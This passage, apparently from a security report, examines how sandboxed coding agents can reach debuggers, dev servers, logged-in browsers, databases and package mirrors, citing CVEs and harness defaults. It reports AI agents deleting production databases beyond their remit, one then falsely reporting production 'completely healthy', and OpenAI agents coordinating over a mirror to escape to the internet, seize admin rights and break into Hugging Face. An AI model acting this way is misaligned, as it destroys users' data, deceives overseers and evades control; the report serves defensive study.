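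When a site's code fails in debug mode, Flask's server shows an interactive debugger in the browser, where a visitor can run any Python code in the site. A PIN protects the debugger, but Flask's *Debugging Application Errors* tells developers not to rely on the PIN for security. If the clinic had built its site with Flask and run it in debug mode, a visitor who got past the PIN on port 3000 would have much the same power as someone using the debugger on port 9229.

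A development server may also forward requests to other programs. Vite has proxy rules that do this for certain addresses, so that a page can get its data from a program on a different port. An agent that can contact only Vite can still use whatever that program offers at those addresses, so the program counts as part of what the agent can reach.

### Flaws in Metro and Vite

Metro is the development server for React Native, a framework for building phone apps. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-11953*, Metro listened on external network interfaces by default, and one of its endpoints let callers start programs on the developer's machine without logging in. On Windows, callers could also run any shell command. Version 20.0.0 of the React Native Community CLI, the command-line tool that starts Metro, fixed the flaw.

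Attackers have exploited this flaw, while most of the others described so far have public demonstrations but no recorded attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 February 2026 and set a deadline of 26 February to address it.

JFrog, the software security company that found the flaw, explains that flaws in development servers are typically exploitable only from the developer's own machine. It says this one was critical because a second fault, Metro's listening address, exposed it to the network. A sandboxed agent that can connect to the laptop's loopback does not need that exposure, because it is already a local caller. It could also exploit the more ordinary flaws that are reachable only locally. The listening address would matter to an agent in an ordinary Linux container, which cannot reach host services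 that listen only on loopback.

Vite listens only on loopback by default, and its recent flaws have let callers read files but not start programs. It sends source files on request, by default only from the project's workspace. Even there, it refuses to serve certain sensitive files, including private keys, Git's internal folder and the `.env` files in which developers often keep passwords.

Two advisories from April 2026 describe failures of these rules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39363* (2026) reports that a function callable over a WebSocket skipped the file check. Versions 6.4.2, 7.3.2 and 8.0.5 fixed this. GitLab's *GHSA-v2wj-q39q-566r* (2026) reports that the server could return files on the forbidden list. GitLab classes the mistake as checking a request before converting it to a standard form, so a different spelling of a forbidden request could pass. Versions 7.3.2 and 8.0.5 fixed that flaw.

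Vite's list of forbidden files has been bypassed more than once. OSV's *CVE-2025-62522* describes an earlier bypass on Windows, and OSV's *GHSA-fx2h-pf6j-xcff*, published in June 2026, describes another. The lists of forbidden addresses in DeepSeek-TUI and Kimi Code could also be bypassed. Vite's documentation now states that it "cannot guarantee that a denied file is inaccessible through an alternative path", since plugins can read files in their own ways.

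Docker's copy of the WebSocket flaw's advisory, *GHSA-p9ff-h696-f583*, lists an application as affected only if its developer explicitly exposed the server to the network. OSV gives the same condition for the 2025 flaw. A developer who lets a sandboxed agent connect to localhost cannot rely on that condition and should install the updates even if the server listens only on loopback.

How much an agent would gain from one of these flaws depends on what its sandbox already lets it read. Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer by default, so a file-reading flaw would add little beyond access to files the developer has chosen to hide. An agent in a container can normally read only the folders shared with it, so a flawed server on the host could expose far more.

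### Debugging endpoints

Metro's developers could remove the harmful operation without making the tool less useful, because nobody needed the development server to start programs for unknown callers. But a debugging endpoint is meant to run the caller's code, so the only way to protect it is to control who can connect.

The clinic's site runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. According to the Node.js debugging guide, a malicious caller who can connect to the debugger may be able to run arbitrary code with the rights of the program being debugged. The debugger listens only on loopback by default, but any program on the same machine still has "unrestricted access". The guide describes this as deliberate, because it lets debugging tools attach conveniently.

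Node.js has some defences against websites. It assigns each process a random identifier, which a debugging tool must supply to connect. The browser's same-origin policy prevents websites from getting the identifier, and Node.js checks the Host header to stop DNS rebinding. Neither measure affects command-line programs. The debugger gives the identifier to any local program that requests it, so the identifier doesn't protect the debugger as a secret token would. The debugger will therefore accept a connection from a sandboxed agent that has access to the port.

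The Node.js documentation recommends debugging a program on another machine through an SSH tunnel instead of exposing the debugger on a public address. The tunnel keeps strangers out, but it opens a port on the developer's laptop that other local programs can use. If the clinic's developer debugged the live site this way, an agent with access to the laptop's loopback interface could run code on the live server.

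OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) describes MCP Inspector as a tool for testing and debugging MCP servers. The developer works in a client, which sends instructions to a proxy that can start programs. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the proxy did not check that its instructions came from the client, so anyone who could send it a request could make it run commands. GitLab rates the flaw critical, at 9.6 out of 10, and classes it as missing authentication for a critical function. Version 0.14.1 fixed it in June 2025. A year later, Microsoft described the same lack of authentication in AutoGen Studio's interface for starting MCP servers.

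An agent can often learn what it needs from a running site without a debugger. Next.js, a framework for building websites, has included an endpoint for coding agents in its development server since version 16. Agents can use it to fetch current errors, find the log file, list the site's addresses and check whether the code compiles. None of the documented tools runs code supplied in the request, so a misled agent can do much less with the endpoint than with a debugger.

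The Next.js endpoint is on by default, and a companion package finds the Next.js development servers running on the machine, so an agent working on one project may also learn about another. Quarkus, a Java framework, leaves its equivalent endpoint off until the developer enables it. When Vite detects a coding agent, it simply copies browser errors and warnings to the server's terminal, where the agent can read them.

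For the clinic's cancellation fault, such a message may be enough. If not, the agent can add print statements for the values it needs and read the output in the log. This is slower than using a debugger, but it doesn't require a debugging port.

### The same server inside the sandbox and on the host

Suppose the clinic's development server and debugger run on Monday inside the agent's sandbox, a microVM with a private copy of the source code and no shared folders. On Tuesday they run on the laptop under the developer's account, from the folder where the agent edits the code, and the sandbox lets the agent connect to both ports. The software and its settings are otherwise the same.

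| What the agent uses | Monday, inside the sandbox | Tuesday, on the host |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary page request | The site's pages | The site's pages |
| A flaw that returns any file | Files in the sandbox | Files that the developer's account can read |
| Automatic reloading after an edit | The edited code runs in the sandbox | The edited code runs with the developer's rights |
| The debugger | The agent's code runs in the sandbox | The agent's code runs with the developer's rights |

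On Monday the debugger helps the agent find out why a cancellation fails but gives it almost no new access, because code run there has the same file and network limits as the agent's own commands. On Tuesday the agent can use the same request to read the developer's SSH keys, change files in the home folder and contact the Docker socket. The Vite advisory likewise lists the files at risk as those on whichever machine runs the server, whether that is a developer's computer or a container.

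A developer can have the agent start the development server, so that the server inherits the sandbox's limits. The developer then needs a port forwarded into the sandbox to see the page.

A server inside the sandbox can still hold credentials that the agent's shell lacks. If the developer gives the site a real payment key but hides it from the shell, the agent can read the key through the debugger. This exposes the payment account, even though the sandbox still protects the laptop.

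Sharing the source folder also weakens the separation, because even if the server never runs on the host, programs there may execute files that the agent has changed. Docker warns that Git's usual display of changes does not include Git hooks, which run when the developer commits or pushes code. It advises treating files from the sandbox like a contribution from an untrusted stranger.

A debugger inside the sandbox also needs protection from callers outside it. OpenClaw can run an agent's browser in the sandbox, with a relay that carries debugging messages to it. OSV's *CVE-2026-43581* (2026) reports that the relay listened on all addresses, which let attackers outside the sandbox reach the browser's debugging interface and control the browser. The advisory rates the flaw critical, at 9.0 out of 10, and version 2026.4.10 fixed it.

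### A debugger attached to a logged-in browser

Agents that build web pages need to see how the pages behave. Google's *Chrome DevTools (MCP) for your AI agent* (2025) compares their work without a browser to programming "with a blindfold on". It announced a tool that lets an agent open pages in Chrome, inspect them and run JavaScript in them. The tool is now called Chrome DevTools for agents, and Google's *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0* (2026) announced its first stable release that May.

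According to Google's *Get started with Chrome DevTools for agents*, the tool starts a new copy of Chrome by default. That copy has its own profile, the data Chrome keeps for a user, including cookies. When someone signs in to a site, the site usually gives the browser a cookie that identifies its later requests. Anyone who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password. A new profile contains none of the developer's cookies, so an agent using it cannot access the developer's accounts.

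Google had already restricted remote debugging of Chrome's default profile to counter cookie theft. In 2024 Chrome began encrypting cookies in a way that made them harder for malware to steal, and some attackers turned to remote debugging to extract them. Chrome 136 therefore began ignoring the start-up settings for remote debugging when they apply to the default profile folder (Harris, 2025, *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*). Developers can still debug a profile in another folder, which uses a different encryption key. Although the change was a response to malware, it also stops developers from opening a debugging port on their default profile for an agent.

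The restriction depends on which folder the browser uses, not on what the folder contains. *Javascript Debugger*, a support article for JetBrains' programming tools, says developers who miss their extensions and settings can keep their preferred browser data in a separate folder and use that for debugging. If they also sign in to their accounts there, a debugger can use those sessions.

In December 2025 Google let agents connect to the browser a developer is already using. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes three safeguards: remote debugging is off until the developer enables it, Chrome asks for permission each time the tool requests a session, and a banner stays on screen during the session. The permission request is a stronger check than Node.js applies, because a person has to accept the connection.

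The feature has good uses. Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* gives the examples of an internal dashboard behind a company sign-in and an error that takes many steps to reproduce. But a developer who wants help with one page has to accept a connection that gives the agent access to all the data in the profile, including every open tab and cookie.

Suppose a cancellation fails only on the clinic's staff dashboard, which requires a login. The developer signs in, opens the page and lets the agent control the browser. That browser is also signed in to the clinic's cloud provider, its code repository and the developer's email. Even if the agent can't access the laptop's files, it can use all of these accounts as the developer. It could, for example, change the live booking system through the cloud provider's website. The agent's requests look like the developer's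 own to each site because they come from the same browser with the same cookies.

Monday's remedy doesn't work here. A browser inside a microVM cannot read the laptop's files, but if the developer signs in to the same accounts there, the agent can still use those accounts. An allowlist would at least limit which sites that browser could contact, but it has no effect on a browser on the host, which connects to the internet directly.

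Port rules may not keep the agent away from the host's browser. Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox, so a browser tool that runs as one of these servers can connect to Chrome even when the agent's commands cannot connect to any local port. Docker's microVM sandboxes have a similar exception. According to Docker, local MCP servers that the developer registers through its gateway run on the host. In both cases, the harness's permission rules, the browser tool or Chrome itself must limit what the agent can do in the browser.

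If the browser tool is also inside the sandbox, it cannot use the permission dialog. For this case, Google instructs developers to start a separate Chrome profile with a debugging port and give the tool the port's address. The sandbox then needs a route to that port on the host. On a Mac with Docker Desktop, the usual route may also lead to the clinic's Node.js debugger, which would be a more serious problem than access to the browser.

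The other OpenClaw flaw involved a browser extension that connected the agent to the user's own tabs through a relay on loopback. Mondoo's *GHSA-mr32-vwc2-5j6h* explains that the relay wrongly trusted any connection from the same machine, without requiring a secret. A website the user visited could therefore connect to the relay through the user's browser. According to NVD (2026), such a site could steal session cookies and run JavaScript in other tabs. The flaw could be exploited only if the extension was installed and active, and version 2026.2.1 fixed it. VulnCheck's first severity score covered only what an attacker could read. A day later VulnCheck added a high impact on integrity, which fits the flaw better because someone who controls a logged-in tab can also change things in the account.

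Google advises developers to connect their own browser only to agents they trust. The advice is sound but incomplete, since a prompt injection on any page the agent reads can mislead even a trustworthy agent. Google's *What's new in DevTools (Chrome 150)* lists settings that restrict which addresses an agent may visit through the tool. A short list of permitted addresses could keep the agent away from the developer's email and cloud provider, though it presumably doesn't restrict other programs that connect to the same browser.

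A fresh profile with a test account is safer. The clinic's developer could create an account for an invented staff member on a test copy of the dashboard and sign in to nothing else. The agent could then reproduce most faults, and a mistake would affect only invented appointments. If the fault appears only in the developer's own account, the developer may have to allow the wider access temporarily, and should first sign out of everything the agent doesn't need.

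## Databases and package mirrors

So far we have treated the clinic's database as harmless because its records are invented and its container is isolated. Many development databases are more exposed. An agent may be able to use one to read files or run programs on the host, collect passwords and personal data, or change the live site.

### Database accounts that can read files and run programs

PostgreSQL, which the clinic uses, can read and write files on the database server and run programs there. An administrator can grant these abilities to a database account through roles, which are named sets of permissions. Crunchy Data's *Predefined Roles*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 16 manual, lists a separate role for each ability. The programs run under the same operating-system account as the database. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that these roles bypass the database's own permission checks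 because they can access any file on the server.

The features have ordinary uses, such as loading a large file into a table. Before version 11, only superusers, the accounts with full control of a database server, had these powers (Paquier, 2018, *Postgres 11 highlight*). The roles added in version 11 let an administrator grant one of these powers without the rest. This often makes no difference on a development machine, because the official PostgreSQL container image makes the account it creates a superuser, and many projects use that account for everything.

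What an agent gains depends on where the database runs. In the clinic's container, a program started through the database has only the container's files and network, so the agent gains very little. If the developer had installed PostgreSQL directly on the Mac with the package manager Homebrew, the database would run under the developer's account. An agent with a superuser login could then run programs with the developer's rights, making the database as dangerous as the debugger. Linux packages usually give PostgreSQL a separate account, which normally cannot read the developer's private files.

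### Missing and default passwords

PostgreSQL's set-up program has long allowed local connections without a password by default. Under this setting, called "trust", anyone who connects locally can log in as any database account, including the superuser, and so can a sandboxed command that can reach the database. A stricter setting, "peer", checks which operating-system account a socket connection comes from. Sandboxed commands usually run under the developer's account, so they pass that check too.

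The official container image will not start until the developer sets a password or turns off the requirement. Even when a password is set, connections from inside the database's container do not need it. Sample configuration files often contain a password such as "postgres" or "example", and developers copy these files.

The clinic's agent already has the database password, so limiting what its account can do works better than strengthening the password. The developer can give the agent an account that owns the booking site's tables but is not a superuser. The agent can then add a column for cancellations, and could still delete every invented appointment by mistake, but it cannot use the database to read files or start programs.

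### Credentials and personal data in the tables

Database tables often hold personal records, login sessions, and keys for outside services such as email or payments. This data usually reaches a development machine when someone copies the live database to reproduce a bug. If the clinic's developer did this, an agent could read patients' details and find the key for the clinic's text-message service. If its sandbox allowed the connection, the agent could then use the key without accessing the database again.

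PostgreSQL can restrict an account to certain rows of a table, such as the patients of one branch. Superusers override these restrictions, but according to pgEdge's copy of the version 18 documentation, the role for reading all data does not. Removing the secrets from the database copy is safer, because then it doesn't matter which account the agent uses.

### A settings file that led to production

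Development tools usually connect to their database using an address and password in a settings file. If the file points to the production database, an agent doing routine work can damage the live system without escaping its sandbox.

This happened at Wisp, which makes blog-publishing software. According to Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published in July 2026, the team's coding agent, Claude Code, was working in a spare copy of the project on a developer's machine. The copy contained a settings file with owner-level credentials for the production database, left over from an earlier debugging session. The agent used these credentials without having gone looking for them.

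An agent meant to compare the database's structure with what the code expected, and noted beforehand that it would make no edits. But it set the production database as the comparison tool's scratch space, which the tool routinely empties, so the tool dropped and rebuilt the live tables. The agent then reported that production was "completely healthy".

Wisp's reconstruction is convincing because two independent records match. The agent's session transcript puts the command at 14:32:39 UTC, and the first new user account appeared in the emptied database 72 seconds later. Wisp also ruled out its automated deployment system as the cause, because that system could run only two database commands, both safe.

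Wisp notes that the same command would have done no damage if the settings had pointed to a local database. An account without the right to drop tables would also have prevented the loss. File restrictions would not have helped, because the settings file was in the agent's working folder and the damage happened on a database server. A network restriction would have helped only if it blocked access to the production database.

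The same mistake caused another accident within weeks. According to *Incident 1676* in the AI Incident Database, on 28 July a developer's Claude Opus 5 agent erased all 22 tables in a personal project's database while repairing its structure. This developer had given the agent production access. Most of the content could later be recovered or rebuilt.

Prisma makes the database tool involved in both cases. Writing for the company in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames such losses on tools more than on agents. The tool erased its scratch database without asking, and only the documentation warned against using a real database for this purpose. On-screen warnings do not work well either, because the message that blocks an agent often names the option that overrides the block. The new version of the tool does not need a scratch database.

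Two agents made the same mistake in one summer, which is good evidence that the tool was badly designed. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from connecting directly and running any command, and that many developers hand over those credentials for convenience. Prisma plans a service that would back up the live database and then make structural changes for the developer, so that neither the developer nor the agent would need the power to modify it.

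The problem was already familiar in July 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur testing an agent from the programming platform Replit. By Lemkin's account, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a "code and action freeze". The freeze was supposed to prevent changes, but the agent still had the access to make them.

In April 2026, an AI agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into mismatched credentials while working on a test copy of the system. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the agent then used a broadly scoped token for the company's hosting provider to delete the production database and its backups with a single request. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Restricting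 the database account would not have prevented the deletion, because the token controlled the storage underneath the database and the agent did not need to log in.

### Why sandboxes have package mirrors

Most software depends on packages, which are ready-made components that developers download from public registries. A sandbox without internet access cannot reach these registries. A package mirror keeps copies of packages on a nearby server and fetches missing ones when a client requests them, so an organization can let its sandboxes connect only to the mirror.

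The mirror still needs its own internet connection, so the sandbox's isolation depends on the mirror using that connection only to fetch packages.

OpenAI ran a mirror of this kind on its own servers, using JFrog's Artifactory software, for the containers in which it trained and tested its models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the mirror let agents install necessary packages with less direct access to the outside and made installation more reliable. Many of the sandboxes used the same credential to access it.

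That credential also let agents store files on the mirror, where other agents could find them. OpenAI had intended most of its agents to work separately, so the mirror also weakened the boundary between sandboxes.

### From a missing file to Hugging Face

According to OpenAI, agents first wrote a file to the mirror on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which its sandbox could not reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror but failed. Four days later, another agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board. The agents did all this with the shared credential and did not need to exploit a flaw.

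Agents then exploited flaws in the mirror to reach the internet and to take control of the mirror itself.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the mirror | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the mirror and scanned the research network | Responders traced an alert to a security test, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
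| 4–6 July | Overloaded the mirror until it failed | Responders found the takeover, took the mirror offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its security tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not detect the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the break-in |

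The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. Some agents looked for the answers instead, reasoning that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement five days later.

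On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, which is normally the worst outcome for a sandbox. OpenAI's outbound network controls still blocked its attempt to reach the internet, and the agent reached it only through the mirror.

### The signs that OpenAI missed

The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June recognized that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route through the network. But according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July takeover did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. The internal team's observation in late May had not changed the leaders' understanding either. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

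This helps explain why the July repair was too narrow. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the parts of the mirror with the known flaw and restricted the requests agents could make. Those were sensible responses to stolen administrator rights, but agents could still contact a mirror that was connected to the internet and had other flaws. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

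The account of these missed signs comes largely from OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, and the AI safety organization Redwood Research sent three people to work at OpenAI for a total of six days. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs.

### What OpenAI changed

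On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and required this class of research workload to run in microVMs. It at first denied these workloads all outbound connections and later removed the mirror from the environment. Unlike the earlier repair, this did not require knowing which flaws the mirror contained.

Under the longer-term rules, high-risk workloads must not access the internet directly or through another service. They can use only a cached service for specific tasks. Separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster enforce these limits, so if one fails, the other still blocks access. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still contact. This is close to Lampson's rule that untrusted services must be confined along with their callers.

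OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors that examine a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI now also requires these monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This removes some of the discretion that let the June test continue.

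OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved those monitors knowing what the agents had done, so the calculation is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of incident.

The changes slowed OpenAI's work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Many research workloads were on hold until they met a tougher security standard. Better isolation may not be enough, either. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

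### How far the case applies to a laptop

The mirror met all four conditions for a bridging service. The agents could reach it, it had an internet connection they lacked, it accepted their requests, and its flaws made harmful operations possible. OpenAI provided it because the agents could not do their work without it, which is much the same reason the clinic's developer provides a database. Two agents in separate sandboxes on the laptop could also, in principle, use a shared database to leave each other messages.

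OpenAI's agents had far more capacity to search for flaws than a developer's single agent has. Axios reports that thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) puts the computing time behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours. The agents were also on a company network, where a compromised service could lead to other machines and more credentials.

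The models were also less restrained than those a developer would normally use. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced their refusals of hacking tasks to measure what they could do. It had trained the main model, an internal research prototype, to be highly persistent. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In a later test, the production ChatGPT harness and its standing instructions made the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The July break-in is therefore a poor guide to how often a released coding agent would behave this way.

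However, the reduced refusals do not explain everything. The attempt on 8 May came from an agent completing a spreadsheet, and the note on 12 May came from one that needed a scientific file. Neither task involved hacking. Research workloads also often lack production safeguards, but these agents were trying to do fairly ordinary work without a resource they needed, which can also happen on a developer's laptop.

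Finally, OpenAI's agents had to discover new flaws, whereas the services on a laptop are often open by design or have published flaws. That difference can shrink quickly for an organization that runs its own mirror. JFrog's advisory list has 43 entries for Artifactory between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one between September 2024 and June 2026. The list does not attribute them all to OpenAI's agents, and part of the increase may reflect closer attention. The increase still suggests that the software had many unreported flaws.

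The last of the 43 vulnerabilities was critical. In the default configuration, it could let anyone who could connect to the mirror gain administrator rights without logging in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting it, and notes that the US government added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September. JFrog has fixed its cloud service, but organizations that host Artifactory themselves have to install the update. Until they do, a sandboxed agent with access to the mirror could take over the mirror without having to find a new vulnerability.

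## How developers configure agent environments

A harness's makers choose its default settings, and many developers probably keep them. Others loosen them, often by approving permission prompts one at a time. The defaults determine whether an agent on a new installation can contact a service such as the clinic's debugger, and they vary considerably between tools.

### Vendor defaults

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the developer turns it on. Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, appears to work the same way, since its documentation lists three ways to enable a sandbox. Codex starts with its sandbox on and network access off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

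The code editor Cursor also uses a sandbox by default. In May 2026 it introduced a recommended mode called Auto-review. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, this mode runs shell commands in the sandbox when they can work there. It sends most other actions to a classifier, a small AI model that decides whether to allow them.

Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, so developers who use them have chosen to isolate their agents. Docker's *Default security posture* lists the sandboxes' limits as of May 2026, and Docker's *Local policy* explains the network rules as of December.

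The last three columns of the table apply to commands inside the sandbox, before the developer changes any other setting.

| Tool | Date of documentation | Sandbox on by default | Host's loopback | Local sockets | Other destinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 21 October 2026 | No | Out of reach | Out of reach on macOS; within reach on Linux without an optional filter | Each new host needs approval |
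| Codex | June 2026 | Yes | Out of reach while the network is off | The optional proxy allows none by default | Out of reach |
| Cursor | October and November 2026 | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Out of reach | No rule in the settings reference | A built-in list of sites that developers use |
| Gemini CLI | Undated | Apparently not | Presumably within reach under the default macOS profile | Depends on the type of sandbox | Within reach under the default macOS profile |
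| Docker Sandboxes | May and December 2026 | Yes, always | Only ports that the developer allows | The SSH agent, but not the Docker socket | Depends on a preset that the developer chooses |

Claude Code by default runs commands without its sandbox if a required component is missing, even when the developer has turned the sandbox on. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

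On Linux, Anthropic's sandbox needs an optional, separately installed component to block local sockets. Without it, the sandbox still stops commands from reaching the debugger's port, but not from reaching local sockets such as Docker's.

Codex has the strictest default of the four harnesses, but that default also prevents the agent from querying the clinic's database on the host. A developer who turns on the network to allow those queries also opens every other loopback port, unless the optional proxy is running. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta in July 2026, that lets the developer allow a single local address or socket. OpenAI gives Docker as an example of a tool that might need a socket.

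According to Cursor's *sandbox.json reference*, the sandbox blocks any destination that no rule allows, but the default network mode adds a long list of permitted sites, including GitHub and all of Google's API addresses. Anthropic warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can give an agent a way to send data out.

Cursor's reference also has a sample configuration for a web project whose agent needs a database on the local network. The sample allows only public sites, and Cursor blocks private addresses by default, so under the reference's rules the agent could not reach that database.

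Docker asks a new user to choose among three network presets. Open allows all outbound TCP traffic, while Balanced allows common destinations such as package registries and code hosts. Locked Down allows only what the developer or an agent-specific add-on permits.

In May 2026 Docker said no policy could open the host's localhost, but it now explains how to allow a single localhost port. It is less clear whether the Open preset alone gives an agent access to localhost. Docker says Open allows every destination, which would include the host's localhost, but its instructions for contacting a host service still call for a rule that names the port. A developer who chooses Open should test whether the agent can reach the debugger.

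### Opening every socket to run the tests

Strict default sandbox settings often make the first test run fail. *Claude Code Sandbox*, a set-up guide from the software company makandra, describes how to let sandboxed tests use a PostgreSQL database. The tests connect through a local socket instead of a port, and the developer turns on a setting that lets the sandbox access all local sockets.

makandra explains that the tool cannot limit access to particular sockets, so the sandbox can use every socket on the system. The company considers this risk acceptable because Claude Code otherwise can't run tests in the sandbox. That may be reasonable on a machine whose other sockets offer little. On a Linux laptop where the developer belongs to the docker group, the same setting would also open the Docker socket, although the tests need only the database.

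### Permissions that developers published

Each project can have a local Claude Code settings file that lists the commands the agent may run without asking. When a developer keeps approving similar commands, Claude Code offers to save a general rule. The file is meant for one developer, but some developers publish theirs, even though Claude Code configures Git to ignore the file when saving a setting there.

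The cybersecurity company UpGuard collected 18,470 of these files from public GitHub repositories, counted the rules in them, and published the results in January (UpGuard, 2026).

| Command allowed with any arguments | What the command does | Share of files |
|---|---|---|
| find | Searches for files | 29.0% |
| rm | Deletes files | 22.2% |
| curl | Sends requests to network addresses | 21.3% |
| git push | Uploads code to a shared repository | 19.7% |
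| Python | Runs a Python program | 14.5% |
| Node.js | Runs a JavaScript program | 14.4% |
| bash | Starts a shell, which can run any command | 2.6% |

Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything.

The rules for curl, Python and Node.js matter most for local services because, when the sandbox is off (the default), an agent with one of these permissions can contact any port on the laptop's loopback interface without asking the user. UpGuard does not report how many of the files also turned on the sandbox.

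These permissions can weaken the sandbox even when it is on. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. The developer normally has to approve the retry, but according to Anthropic, a rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. A developer who once chose not to be asked about curl again may therefore have also allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Turning off these retries prevents this.

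UpGuard overstates the danger in two places. It treats unrestricted use of `find` as permission to run any other command, because `find` has an option that does so. Claude Code excludes that option from general approvals, so the developer still gets a prompt. UpGuard also counts the 4,101 files that allow unrestricted deletion as 4,101 users, although one person may have published several. People who publish a file that Git normally ignores may also be less careful than other developers, or newer to the tool.

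### A much lower count

A later study, *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer broad permissions. It examined whole repositories instead of single files, and looked for projects that advertised their agent tools through GitHub topics, README files, curated lists and plugin marketplaces.

Removing duplicates and sparse repositories left 3,171 repositories. Of these, 511 were collections of skills, which are reusable instructions for particular tasks. The other 2,660 were "setups", which had at least two kinds of agent configuration.

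The researchers scanned the files in September 2026, and a second program checked the scanner's findings. An AI model then judged the disputed cases, and one researcher reviewed the classifications by hand. Only 67 setups, or 2.5%, had a broad execution grant, which is a rule that lets an agent freely use a shell, a programming language or another tool that can run code.

The human reviewer agreed with the final labels in 93.3% of all cases, but in only 70.7% of the cases the model had judged. That disagreement matters little for broad execution grants, because the review removed none of the 67 setups in that category. A bigger problem was that both programs had made the same mistake about `find` as UpGuard. Correcting it removed 16 setups from the category.

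### Why the two results differ

UpGuard's 22.2% and the 2.5% reported by Kapner and colleagues measure different things.

| | UpGuard | Kapner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they examined | Local settings files | Repositories with several kinds of agent configuration |
| Sample | 18,470 files | 2,660 setups |
| Main figure | 22.2% allow unrestricted deletion | 2.5% have a broad execution grant |
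| Closest comparison | At least 14.5% allow unrestricted use of a tool that can run code | 12.6% of setups with hook or settings files have a broad execution grant |

Every file in UpGuard's sample was a permission file. In the later study, only 533 of the 2,660 setups contained settings or hooks (commands that the harness runs at set moments). The other 2,127 could not contain a broad execution grant but still counted in the total. Among the 533, 12.6% had such a grant.

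The definitions also differ. Permission to delete any file is not an execution grant, because the deletion command can't run other programs. UpGuard's 14.5% figure for Python is a better comparison, though it is a minimum for execution grants, since some files without a Python rule presumably allowed Node.js or a shell.

On this comparison, the figures are 12.6% and at least 14.5%, so most of the apparent conflict disappears, though some difference probably remains. The group of 533 includes setups that have hooks but no list of permitted commands, which lowers its figure. Developers also prepare public setups for other people to use, whereas a local file accumulates one person's approvals. Neither study compares its results with the other's, so measuring the remaining gap would require applying one definition to both sets of files.

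Kapner and colleagues found a more common problem in MCP server settings. Of the 1,063 setups that configured these servers, 24.5% named a package without a version, so the same configuration may run different code after the package is updated. Because Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox, a malicious update could reach the host without an open port or a mounted socket.

### How few repositories contain settings

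These studies describe developers who published agent configuration, and most projects publish none. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (Galster, Mohsenimofidi et al., 2026) began with 40,585 actively maintained GitHub repositories, selected in March 2026. After an AI model filtered out tutorials and other repositories that were not software projects, 36,710 remained. Of those, 4,738, or about 13%, had configuration for any of the five agent tools studied.

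Most of that configuration was plain-language instructions, such as descriptions of the code or the team's style rules. The dataset has only 472 settings files, so at most 1.3% of the projects had one. Of the 2,525 repositories with Claude Code configuration, 16.4% included settings.

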